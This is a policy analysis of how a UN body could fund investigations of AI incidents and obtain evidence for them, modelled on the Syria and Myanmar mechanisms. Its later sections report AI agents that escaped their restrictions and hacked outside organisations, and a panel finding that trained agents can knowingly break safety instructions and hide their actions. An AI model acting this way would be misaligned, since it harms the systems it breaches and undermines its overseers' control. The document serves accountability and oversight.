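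Meanwhile, under the UN80 reform programme, Guterres proposed cutting resources by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent for 2026, and the Assembly largely agreed, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. In *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), Navarro points out that a smaller budget doesn't help much if members still pay late.

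The cuts and the cash shortage also reinforce each other. Nearly all the human rights posts cut in the 2026 budget were empty because of the hiring freeze. Late payments had led to these vacancies, which made the posts easy to abolish. A new AI body would begin with every post vacant, so its head should fill the most important ones within weeks, even if that means a less thorough search.

### What the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms had to give up

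The Syria mechanism began with voluntary contributions, which let its sponsors postpone a budget fight. It moved to the regular budget in 2020, and its core funding has not grown since, according to its *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026). By the end of January 2026 it had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions, including 107 requests in the previous year. The Assembly had urged the Secretary-General to seek more money for this work, but the proposed 2026 budget was 14.5 per cent below the 2025 level and abolished 12 posts.

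Donations did not fill the gap. The mechanism lost 18 donor-funded posts in 2024, when its trust fund ran out. In January 2026 it had 60 approved core posts, six of them vacant, and another 16 posts funded by donors. It estimated a shortfall of $7.5 million for the year, including $3.5 million for a possible permanent presence in Syria.

In response, the staff declined requests for witness interviews and analysis, narrowed their searches of stored evidence, and took longer to answer prosecutors. This happened just as the new Syrian government was opening the country to them. In April 2026 the mechanism's head, Robert Petit, told the Assembly that his investigators could work on Syrian territory for the first time, according to the IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* (2026). He also warned that they could not collect and preserve evidence effectively without enough staff and money.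 The mechanism may therefore be unable to make full use of access that took eight years to win.

The Myanmar mechanism had an approved budget of about $15 million in 2025 but could use only 73 per cent of it, or roughly $11 million. For 2026 it also lost a fifth of its core-funded staff. The mechanism's deputy head, Kaoru Okuizumi, said an earlier, harsher proposal could eliminate 27 positions, a third of its staff, according to AFP's *UN rights work facing 'existential threat' amid targeted cuts*.

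The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar reported in 2026 that the only donor to its projects on witness protection and on analysing Burmese-language evidence had stopped paying, and had also withdrawn from an open-source investigations project with several backers. Both single-donor projects were essential, because investigators should not encourage witnesses to talk if they cannot protect them, and much of the evidence about Myanmar is in Burmese. Relying on one donor for them was arguably a worse mistake than relying on donations in general, since the open-source project could at least continue with its other donors.

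An AI body should therefore use its regular budget to pay for evidence storage, security and whistleblower protection. Donations are better suited to work that it can stop without harming anyone, such as training courses or additional research.

### The AI Panel's donors and borrowed staff

The AI Panel got no new regular budget money. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". It also encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, as long as the contributions "are made public". These two clauses made the resolution much easier to adopt by consensus, since no state had to agree to pay.

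When Guterres presented the 40 candidates in February 2026, a South African journalist asked how the UN would support them when it expected to run out of cash in July. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the subject was of global interest. He also expected members to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules. He was partly right, as the rules changed and donors came forward.

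The four donors named in the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave both money and help in kind, and according to the report the Panel could not have done its work without them. No amounts have been published, so readers cannot tell whether Germany gave far more or far less than the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The resolution allows this because it requires contributions to be public but does not specify that the amounts must be.

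The same report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine came from the UN's digital technology office and 12 from six other parts of the UN system. Nine of the 21 served as rapporteurs, three helped with editing and drafting, and two handled fundraising and logistics. Many presumably had other duties, so their work for the secretariat probably amounted to fewer than 21 full-time jobs.

This arrangement was enough to produce the first report, but the Panel still has to ask for money. Its members met more than 60 times online and once in person, at a three-day retreat in Madrid in April. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly in June that the retreat had been vital to the drafting and said, "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Even the much older climate panel, the IPCC, depends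 on voluntary contributions. It froze a vacant junior post and wrote to governments for more money, according to an IPCC fundraising paper (2026).

A scientific panel can survive like this because it can publish a shorter report or meet online. An investigative body with borrowed staff would struggle more. Staff may have to return to their home agency in the middle of a case, and that agency may have its own relationship with the company under investigation.

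### A budget for an AI incident body

The Myanmar mechanism's budget is a rough guide to what staff would cost if the Assembly created the incident body outlined in the earlier draft mandate. If 27 positions were a third of the mechanism's staff, it had about 81, and a $15 million budget works out to about $185,000 per position, including overheads. That is probably too low because donors paid for some of the positions, so $200,000 per person is a reasonable planning figure. At that rate, the Syria mechanism's 60 core and 16 donor-funded posts would cost about $15 million a year.

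The AI body could manage with 50 people: 18 investigators and analysts, 12 engineers, eight lawyers, six security and computing staff, and six managers and administrators. It would have fewer staff than either mechanism but would spend much more on technology. To find out why an AI agent misbehaved, the body's engineers might need to rebuild the conditions of the incident and run the model hundreds of times. The budget allows $1 million for each reconstruction, including computing time and outside specialists, but actual costs could vary a lot between cases.

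The table shows the body's budget at full funding and at the 73 per cent that the Myanmar mechanism had in 2025.

| Item | Full funding | 73 per cent | What the body would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $10.0 million | $8.4 million | Eight of 50 posts |
| Technical evaluation | $5.0 million | $2.2 million | Three of five reconstructions |
| Secure computing and storage | $3.0 million | $2.8 million | Spare capacity for a second large case |
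| Travel and visiting experts | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | Half of its site visits |
| Whistleblower protection and translation | $1.0 million | $0.7 million | Help for some sources, and slower translation |
| Total | $20.0 million | $14.6 million | $5.4 million |

Technical evaluation takes the largest cut because the other big items are hard to reduce mid-year. Staff have contracts, and the body cannot switch off the servers that hold its evidence. If its managers cut only staff, they would have to lose 27 people, more than half the total. With the cuts in the table, the body could still interview people, collect logs and publish reports, but in three cases out of five it would have to rely on the company's own explanation of why the model had failed.

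A 73 per cent year is also not an especially pessimistic assumption, because the UN would receive only 78 per cent of its regular budget if the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid in full and on time. The body's managers would not know in January how much money would arrive that year, so they would probably hold back on the first few investigations in case the money ran out before a more serious incident in the autumn.

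National institutes spend far more. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, had about £66 million a year in 2025, or close to $90 million. The UN would not need to match that budget, because an incident body would do a much narrower range of work. But the gap would matter when hiring, because the UN's pay scale is far below what leading AI companies offer senior engineers, and national institutes can often pay more too.

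Governments could lend the body experts for free, but the Assembly has restricted this practice since 1997, partly because rich countries were supplying most of the staff. The Assembly could make an exception for short technical assignments. The body would then need a rule against using American experts on an American company's case, or Chinese experts on a Chinese one, which would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people.

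### Should AI companies or foundations pay?

A large AI company could easily cover the missing $5.4 million, and arguably should, because companies that create a risk ought to help pay for investigating it. Taxpayers in countries with no AI industry might reasonably object to paying instead. Medicines regulators in the United States and Europe already get much of their income from the companies they oversee.

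However, the law requires those companies to pay their fees, so they cannot withhold money over a decision they dislike, as a voluntary donor can. If OpenAI supplied a quarter of the budget, the body's investigators would know that a harsh report might lead to several colleagues losing their jobs, even if the company never made a threat. The body should refuse money from any company it might investigate and from that company's major investors.

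Donated computing needs the same rule as cash. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* warns that a proposed global AI fund could deepen countries' dependence on technology firms if those firms contributed computing, models and expertise. A company that provided the servers for an investigation might also be able to see which tests the engineers were running, and when. The $3 million for secure computing should therefore come from the regular budget, and the body should rent capacity from a firm with no part in the case or use a public supercomputer.

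Foundations are a harder case. They have no models for the body to investigate, and they can often decide faster than governments. But much of the private money interested in AI comes from technology fortunes, and a foundation may have views about which risks deserve attention. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, co-written by Anamitra Deb, a managing director at Omidyar Network, urges philanthropists to fund a new international AI body. A funder can properly argue in public for what it wants to fund, but the paper shows that donors can help decide which institutions exist.

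Critics of the Panel depend on some of the same money. Tucker and colleagues called for the Panel to publish the amount and conditions of every donation, and to pool contributions so that nobody could link a government's money to a particular finding. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed in a note that it, too, had received grants from Omidyar Network.

Publishing the amounts is practical. The UN climate secretariat lists what each donor has paid, to the dollar, in the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). The fund received $36,986,295 in the first eight months of 2026, including $12,050,000 from Bloomberg Philanthropies. Four foundations gave just over half the total. The list is a good model for disclosure, but the fund itself is a poor model for independence because losing Bloomberg alone would remove almost a third of its income.

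An AI body could copy the list and add a limit, such as allowing no donor to provide more than 5 per cent of the body's annual income. On a budget of $20 million, the limit would be $1 million, about the cost of one reconstruction. Donors would pay into a common pool for at least three years and could not choose the cases. Some donors would give less or nothing on these terms.

A compulsory fee would be a better way to make companies contribute. The Assembly cannot tax them, but national governments can. A group of countries could charge developers for permission to sell advanced AI systems in their markets and pass the proceeds to the UN pool. The 5 per cent limit could not apply to these governments, since a few large markets would supply most of the money. The governments could still withdraw, but a company that disliked a report would have to lobby several of them to change their laws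 before it could stop paying.

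## Getting evidence without the power to compel it

The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms both built large collections of evidence about countries whose governments would not let them in. Most of it came from refugees, leaked documents, online videos and other organisations. But a few companies would hold most of the evidence about an AI incident.

### Two governments that refused entry

The head of the Syria mechanism first visited Damascus on 21 December 2024, exactly eight years after the Assembly's vote and thirteen days after Bashar al-Assad's government fell.

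The new authorities have been far more helpful, but they still decide when investigators may come. The IIIM reported in February 2026 that its senior staff had visited almost every month in 2025. In May 2025 the mechanism asked to open an office in Damascus, and later to station one liaison officer there in the meantime. Both requests were still pending at the end of January 2026, and the authorities were approving missions one at a time. Two other countries had asked for evidence from inside Syria about the old government's prisons and use of chemical weapons, and the mechanism had started to collect it.

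After eight years of working from abroad, the mechanism still had gaps in its evidence. It paused its case file on chemical and conventional attacks in 2017, partly because it needed government archives and witnesses on Syrian territory. Victims' testimony and videos can often show that an attack happened, but a record of the order is more likely to be in those archives.

The Myanmar mechanism has never entered Myanmar. The authorities there have ignored more than two dozen requests for information and access. By mid-2025 the mechanism had nevertheless gathered material from more than 1,300 sources, including almost 600 eyewitnesses.

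### How the mechanisms worked from outside

Both mechanisms started with evidence others had gathered. When the Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar closed in 2019, it handed its files to the Myanmar mechanism. The Commission of Inquiry on Syria still passes material to the Syria mechanism and puts it in touch with witnesses. Insiders supplied some of the most important evidence about Syria. A military police photographer known as Caesar smuggled out about 53,000 images, many showing the bodies of people who had died in detention.

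Investigators then looked for witnesses abroad. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh from August 2017, and millions of Syrians were living in Turkey, Lebanon and Germany. Interviewers need permission from the country where a witness lives, so a mechanism shut out of one state still depends on the consent of others. Before an interview, staff assess whether talking could endanger the witness, arrange an interpreter and ask the witness which courts or governments may see the statement.

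Online material needs a different kind of checking. An investigator saves a copy of a video before anyone deletes it, compares the buildings and hills in it with satellite images to establish where it was filmed, and uses shadows or other footage to estimate when. The Syria mechanism now teaches these methods to interns in a two-month course.

Other organisations will usually share confidential material only under an agreement. By January 2026 the Syria mechanism had 108 such agreements with governments, UN bodies, international organisations and civil society groups. Some took a long time to arrange. The chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW, could share what it knew about the 2018 attack on Douma only after its member states had adopted a decision and it had signed a memorandum with the mechanism.

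Finally, staff have to store the evidence so that a court can trust it years later. The Syria mechanism (IIIM) reports that it processed 96 batches in 2025. A batch might be one hard drive or the record of one interview. Investigators record where each item came from and who has handled it. They calculate a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A 1946 convention makes documents held by the UN inviolable, so police in member states that have joined it cannot lawfully seize them.

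All this worked because thousands of people had evidence of the crimes. Many of those who fled had seen the attacks themselves, and some had filmed them.

### When a company has the evidence: Facebook and Myanmar

The closest precedent for AI is the effort to get data from Facebook about the persecution of the Rohingya. In 2018 the fact-finding mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where most users thought of it as the internet. The mission judged the company's response slow and ineffective, though improved in the preceding months.

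The mission had reported a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly helping the investigators. Commenters called for his death. After each of four complaints, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The company removed it several weeks later, after the mission raised it with a contact at the company.

The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar specifically. Without those figures, the mission could not properly assess the company's response. It did not settle how far posts had led to violence, and called for an independent examination of this.

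When the mission announced its findings in August 2018, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages, including those of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. Almost 12 million people had followed the pages and accounts. Facebook kept copies of what it removed, and the Myanmar mechanism asked for them. In August 2020 the mechanism's head, Nicholas Koumjian, complained publicly that the company had still not handed over evidence of serious crimes. Later that month Facebook supplied a first set of data, which the mechanism considered only a partial response to its requests.

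Cooperation then improved. By September 2022 Facebook had shared millions of items from networks of accounts it had shut down for concealing who ran them. In 2024 the mechanism published an analysis of 43 Facebook pages, many of which looked like fan or entertainment pages. It concluded that the military had secretly used them to run a coordinated hate campaign, which included more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech. A company can provide crucial evidence voluntarily, but this evidence came years after the violence of 2017, and Facebook decided what to hand over.

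The Gambia tried to compel evidence instead. It had sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, and in June 2020 it asked a federal court in Washington to order Facebook to produce data for the case. A US law lets judges order evidence for use before foreign and international tribunals. Facebook objected that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose what users send each other.

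In September 2021 a magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, ruled for The Gambia, reasoning that the privacy law did not protect content Facebook had removed. Three months later a more senior judge, James Boasberg, overturned the part of the order covering users' private communications. He held that the law still covered the copies Facebook had kept, even though the users could no longer access them.

That privacy law would probably be a much smaller obstacle in an AI case, because records of a company's internal tests contain few private messages between users, although customers' conversations with a chatbot would raise the same problem. The larger difficulty is that an AI body that only established facts probably could not apply, since in 2022 the US Supreme Court limited this kind of order to proceedings before governmental or intergovernmental bodies that decide cases. Australia could apply for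 an order to support its own criminal investigation of the intrusion into its health statistics database, and then share the results with the UN unless the judge restricted their use.

### Asking by letter

Special procedures, the unpaid experts the Human Rights Council appoints, can write to any company without a new mandate. After receiving an allegation, an expert sends the company a letter that describes it and asks questions. The company normally has 60 days to answer. The UN then publishes the letter and any reply in a database. The only consequence for a company that ignores the letter is that everyone can see it did not answer.

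In July 2018, the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the definition of terrorism the company used when deciding what to remove. She argued that the definition treated every non-state group that used violence for political ends as terrorist, and that governments could exploit it to silence opponents. Facebook had published the definition, so she didn't need internal documents to make her argument. A letter about an AI incident would more often have to ask for facts that only the company knew.

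Writing to American technology companies can also be risky for the sender. In 2025 Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, contacted more than 45 companies and other organisations before naming them in a report. Fifteen replied. The report discussed Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir. In July the United States imposed sanctions on her, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed her letters to American companies among the reasons. Albanese had also urged the International Criminal Court to investigate executives, so a letter asking how long a company keeps its logs would be less provocative, but few unpaid experts would want to risk sanctions by sending one.

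Letters are most useful for narrow questions. An expert could ask OpenAI whether it still has the full record of a particular test, when it plans to delete that record, and who decided when to tell the victim. A refusal to answer would be informative too.

### What the AI Panel relied on

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for a brief that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published on 21 September. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems.

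OpenAI had less control over Hugging Face's disclosures than over any of the others. A victim has little reason to protect the company whose agents attacked it, and it keeps its own records. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But investigators cannot learn from a victim's logs how OpenAI trained the agents or what its staff knew.

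On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, released a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

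Before it began this work, METR had said that a thorough investigation would require outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. They might also need OpenAI to retrain a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected this to take weeks or months, The Decoder reported, though it thought a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI's offices were an investigation of the narrower kind.

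The AI Panel's brief described events from May onwards, but METR had focused mostly on one week in July. The Panel presumably had to rely mainly on OpenAI for what happened inside the company in the other weeks.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already identified this weakness in the Preliminary Report it presented in July as a shared evidence base for governments. The Panel warned that safety assurances rest heavily on what developers choose to disclose. It also found that most countries lack the technical capacity to evaluate advanced models themselves, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*. Better disclosure would therefore solve only part of the problem. Computing power is also concentrated, with the United States controlling 75 per cent of the total in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent.

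### Authorities that can demand answers

Governments have been using much stronger powers. In early August, 15 US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*).

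California followed with a subpoena about a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), demanding more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware, whose justice department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

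On 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act also lets the office evaluate a model directly, with access to the source code if necessary, and fine a company that withholds information or gives misleading answers.

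According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU is also investigating Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations.

Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches in these cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. In late November the Commission was still questioning both companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

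| | METR | EU AI Office | US state attorneys general | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | OpenAI's agreement | AI Act | State law | None beyond what others publish or volunteer |
| Access in this case | Six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI's report, then answers to questions | Records produced under subpoena | Company disclosures, METR's findings and research |
| Who limits the inquiry | OpenAI, including the dates | EU law and courts | State law and courts | The Panel's mandate and its sources |
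| Penalty for refusing | None | Fines | Court orders and penalties | None |
| Likely public result | Report published in August | A decision, probably with confidential parts removed | A lawsuit, a settlement or nothing | Brief published in September |

The authorities with the strongest powers will probably learn the most, but other countries may wait a long time to see what they found. Regulators keep much of a file confidential while a case is open, and a company that settles may never have to publish the underlying records. Of the three kinds of investigator that dealt with OpenAI directly, METR had the weakest claim to access, yet it published a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack. The AI Panel could use that account in September, but not anything the EU or the states had obtained in confidence.

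### The argument over the brief

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (6 October 2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson accused the Panel of presenting a corporate failure as a technical mystery. They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts were to be expected because the agents had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak rules. They also questioned why the Panel had chosen this incident for its first brief, and thought it should have given more attention to corporate liability.

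Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the Panel used the agents' written reasoning. The Panel explained in the brief that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand and did not imply humanlike minds. But it also wrote that agents had "willingly" risked no reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues replied that the agents' written reasoning reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context, and does not reveal intentions.

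This warning is fair about motives but less persuasive about conduct. If one agent sends another a plan and the second carries it out, the message is useful evidence of how the attack happened, whatever motives either system may have. An investigator can check the message against the logged actions. The Panel's readers could not, because they had only the extracts that OpenAI and METR had published.

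The brief probably also emphasises the agents because of the sources available to the Panel. METR's published investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The Panel's 40 scientists had no comparable independent study of OpenAI's management that examined who approved the tests, whether security staff had raised concerns, and why the company took at least a week to notice the problem. The critics' complaint is therefore also an argument for creating an investigator who can question executives.

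In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" at the company. It was more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security at one company would not remove that concern.

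Liability may also be harder to establish than the critics suggest. The main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and no clear culprit exists when an AI system acts by itself, as Fischer and Presta point out. A negligence claim could avoid that problem, but the victim would still have to show what OpenAI knew and what precautions it rejected, which again requires internal records.

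The best argument for the brief is that it quickly gave every government a common account. The Panel published it less than four weeks after the OpenAI and METR reports, at the start of the Assembly's busiest week. The Panel separated what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do, declined to estimate the probability of a severe loss of control, and described safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. For a government without its own AI institute, having the brief was far better than waiting for the EU to finish.

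### Which substitutes for entry would work for AI

Of the substitutes for compulsion used in Syria and Myanmar, whistleblowers are the most likely to work for AI. One engineer with access to the right records could be as important to an AI investigation as Caesar was to the Syrian cases. The EU AI Office has launched a channel for whistleblowers, and California's AI safety law protects some employees who report serious risks to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities. The law does not list the UN, so it probably would not protect an engineer who reported only to a UN body.

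Leaked AI records would also be harder to authenticate than photographs of bodies, because anyone can type a convincing transcript of an AI agent misbehaving. Companies could regularly deposit digital fingerprints of their logs with an outside organization. These would let investigators check whether a leaked file matched the original, without revealing the logs' contents to the organization. A company could still leave an embarrassing log out of the deposit, so the system would need to detect missing logs as well as altered ones.

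Published documents are less useful in AI investigations. AI companies publish a great deal about their models, and investigators can compare successive reports for contradictions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 described 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder, but METR could do this because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it extensive non-public information. Satellite images can show a data centre's size and roughly how much cooling it has, but not what a model did on its servers.

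Data from governments would be more useful, since regulators and prosecutors can compel a company to answer and the UN cannot. But governments would have to agree to share it. The EU's AI Act protects companies' confidential information and allows exchanges with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, but a UN investigator may not count as one. The EU could solve this by adopting a clear legal basis for sharing, as the OPCW's members did for the Syria mechanism. It should do so before the next incident, because negotiating during a live case would be much slower.

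The United States would be a less willing source. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website, and that the company had itself reported the episode to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The US government may soon have a better record of AI incidents than any other government. But it has opposed even a UN panel that only reviews research, so the UN should probably expect summaries at most.

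State laws are unlikely to fill the gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the laws' narrow definition of such an incident. Developers also send these reports to state officials, who may have no reason to pass them on to the UN.

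Victims can be good sources when they know that they are victims. Syrian refugees knew they had been bombed without the government telling them, but an organisation breached by an AI agent may not know until the developer reports it. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached the health statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. By then, a victim may have overwritten its logs. A UN body could help by publishing technical signs of an intrusion, so that other organisations could search their systems before the evidence disappeared.

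The remaining substitute is an agreement with the companies themselves. METR's arrangement with OpenAI shows that a developer may open its offices after a serious embarrassment. It also shows why the terms should be settled beforehand, when neither side knows which company will have the next incident. A standing agreement could require a company to:

- notify the UN body within 72 hours of discovering that an AI system has escaped its controls;
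- freeze all related logs and model versions, including those from the weeks before the escape;
- let investigators decide which dates, models and employees to examine;
- let them rerun the models on the company's computers, with an independent expert deciding disputes over redactions;
- accept publication of the findings without a right to edit them.

Companies might voluntarily share some evidence with the UN in exchange for fewer overlapping inquiries, if national authorities agreed to use the UN's findings. Their lawyers would worry that people suing the companies could obtain whatever was disclosed. The UN's legal immunity might reassure them, but it could also keep evidence from victims who deserved to see it. Any agreement to share evidence should therefore leave victims free to demand the original records from the company in court.

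The table shows how little of the important evidence exists outside the developer.

| Evidence | Who else might have it | Best route without compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Traces on a victim's systems | The victim and its government | Ask the victim |
| Records of computing use | A cloud company, if the developer rents its computers | An agreement with the cloud company or its government |
| Decisions by managers | Current and former employees | Interviews and whistleblowers |
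| Internal safety tests | An outside evaluator that ran some of them | A contract that allows the evaluator to share results |
| Logs of an agent's actions and reasoning | A regulator that has demanded copies | Data sharing, or an agreement with the developer |
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour | Usually nobody | Supervised tests on the developer's computers |

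Outside evaluators deserve more attention as a source of evidence. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, so at least one organisation besides Google could have known. According to Fischer and Presta, the public found out almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about it. Governments could require that evaluators' contracts let them report directly to a national authority or a UN body. Some companies might then hire more compliant evaluators, unless every major market imposed the same requirement.

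Model weights and logs are the hardest evidence to get. Investigators can describe what an agent did from its logs, but they need the model to test whether it would do it again. Without the logs, they may be unable to recreate the conditions that affected its behavior. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time a UN body arranges a visit.

The UN would have the fewest ways to get evidence if an AI escaped but harmed nobody outside the laboratory. There would be no outside victims to provide logs, and governments might not know there was anything to ask about. Unless the company had agreed to report such cases, investigators would have to rely on an employee or outside evaluator who was willing to speak.

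## Putting the findings to use

The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms cannot arrest or try anyone. "We're not a court, we're not police," Nicholas Koumjian, the head of the Myanmar mechanism, told reporters in August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Their files matter only if a prosecutor, judge or government uses them. An AI body would also depend on others to use its findings, but it would have fewer obvious users than the Syria mechanism, whose evidence war crimes prosecutors wanted.

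### From the Syria mechanism to a Swedish courtroom

By January 2026, the Syria mechanism (IIIM) had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions. The requests concerned 362 investigations and prosecutions, and the mechanism had helped with 259 of these, or 72 per cent. Its staff searched the stored evidence, located and interviewed witnesses, helped them testify and sometimes gave expert evidence in court.

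National courts can hear such cases on two main grounds. Many countries can try their own citizens for crimes committed abroad. Some also have universal jurisdiction, which lets them try certain international crimes wherever they happened and whoever committed them. In practice the authorities usually have to be able to arrest the suspect, so a typical defendant is a Syrian who moved to Europe or a European who joined Islamic State (IS).

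Lina Ishaq, a Swedish citizen, took her family to Syria in 2013 and settled in Raqqa the next year. In March 2022, after her return to Sweden, a Stockholm court sentenced her to six years in prison for war crimes. That year Swedish investigators began working with the Syria mechanism and UNITAD, a UN team investigating IS, to collect evidence of crimes against the Yazidis, a religious minority. In December 2022 UNITAD started interviewing victims who identified Ishaq, according to the International Crimes Database. In 2025 Ishaq was sentenced to 12 years for genocide and other crimes because she had held three Yazidi women and six children as slaves, BBC's *Swedish woman convicted of genocide for IS crimes against Yazidis* reported.

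The Syria mechanism lists Ishaq's conviction among those it supported, but it probably played a secondary part. UNITAD conducted the interviews that identified her, and Sweden had jurisdiction because of her nationality, according to TRIAL International's *Lina Laina Ishaq*. Still, victims' accounts alone rarely prove genocide or war crimes. For genocide, prosecutors must also show that the perpetrator meant to destroy a group, and for war crimes, that the crime was connected to an armed conflict. A central archive can supply this background evidence to many courts.

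Prosecutors have described that benefit in testimonials the IIIM (2025) published. Reena Devgun, a Swedish senior prosecutor, wrote that the mechanism's cooperation had "enabled convictions on a variety of charges". Another testimonial calls the mechanism's brief on when the Syrian conflict began "our most important evidence regarding this question". Holger Schneider-Glockzin, a German federal prosecutor, said its information helped extend an indictment to international crimes. The mechanism naturally chose favourable comments, but these describe specific changes to cases.

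The mechanism also supported convictions in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and investigations that led French judges to issue warrants for Bashar al-Assad. Syria had not scheduled any trials of the former government's officials by January 2026. Syrian law still allows the death penalty, so the mechanism's terms of reference limit what it can share with the country's courts.

### Three routes for the evidence on Myanmar

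The Myanmar mechanism (IIMM) contributed to the investigations that led the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to request an arrest warrant in November 2024 for Min Aung Hlaing, then commander of Myanmar's armed forces. Myanmar is not a member of the court, but the court's judges had allowed the investigation because the Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, which is a member, so part of the alleged crime of deportation took place there. Two years after the request, the judges had apparently still not issued a warrant. Lawyers quoted by the Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026) thought one was still needed.

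Argentina moved faster. Rohingya living in Britain and Bangladesh had filed a complaint there, and the Argentine courts accepted a duty to investigate crimes against humanity even when the crimes have no link to Argentina. In February 2025 a judge in Buenos Aires used the mechanism's evidence when ordering arrest warrants for Min Aung Hlaing and 24 others, according to IIMM's *Myanmar Mechanism advances its identification of perpetrators*. But other countries have to make the arrests. Min Aung Hlaing is now Myanmar's president, and AFP's *Myanmar ex-junta chief set for first Thailand visit as civilian leader* (2026) reported that he was due to visit Thailand in August 2026.

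The mechanism had its greatest effect in The Gambia's genocide suit against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, a case that could not lead to prison sentences. In 2020 the Human Rights Council called on the mechanism to cooperate with the judges. The mechanism gave both sides nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, notes of two meetings with military defectors and a sworn statement by Koumjian. Both sides relied extensively on this material at the hearings of January 2026, according to IIMM's *Bulletin Issue 16* (2026).

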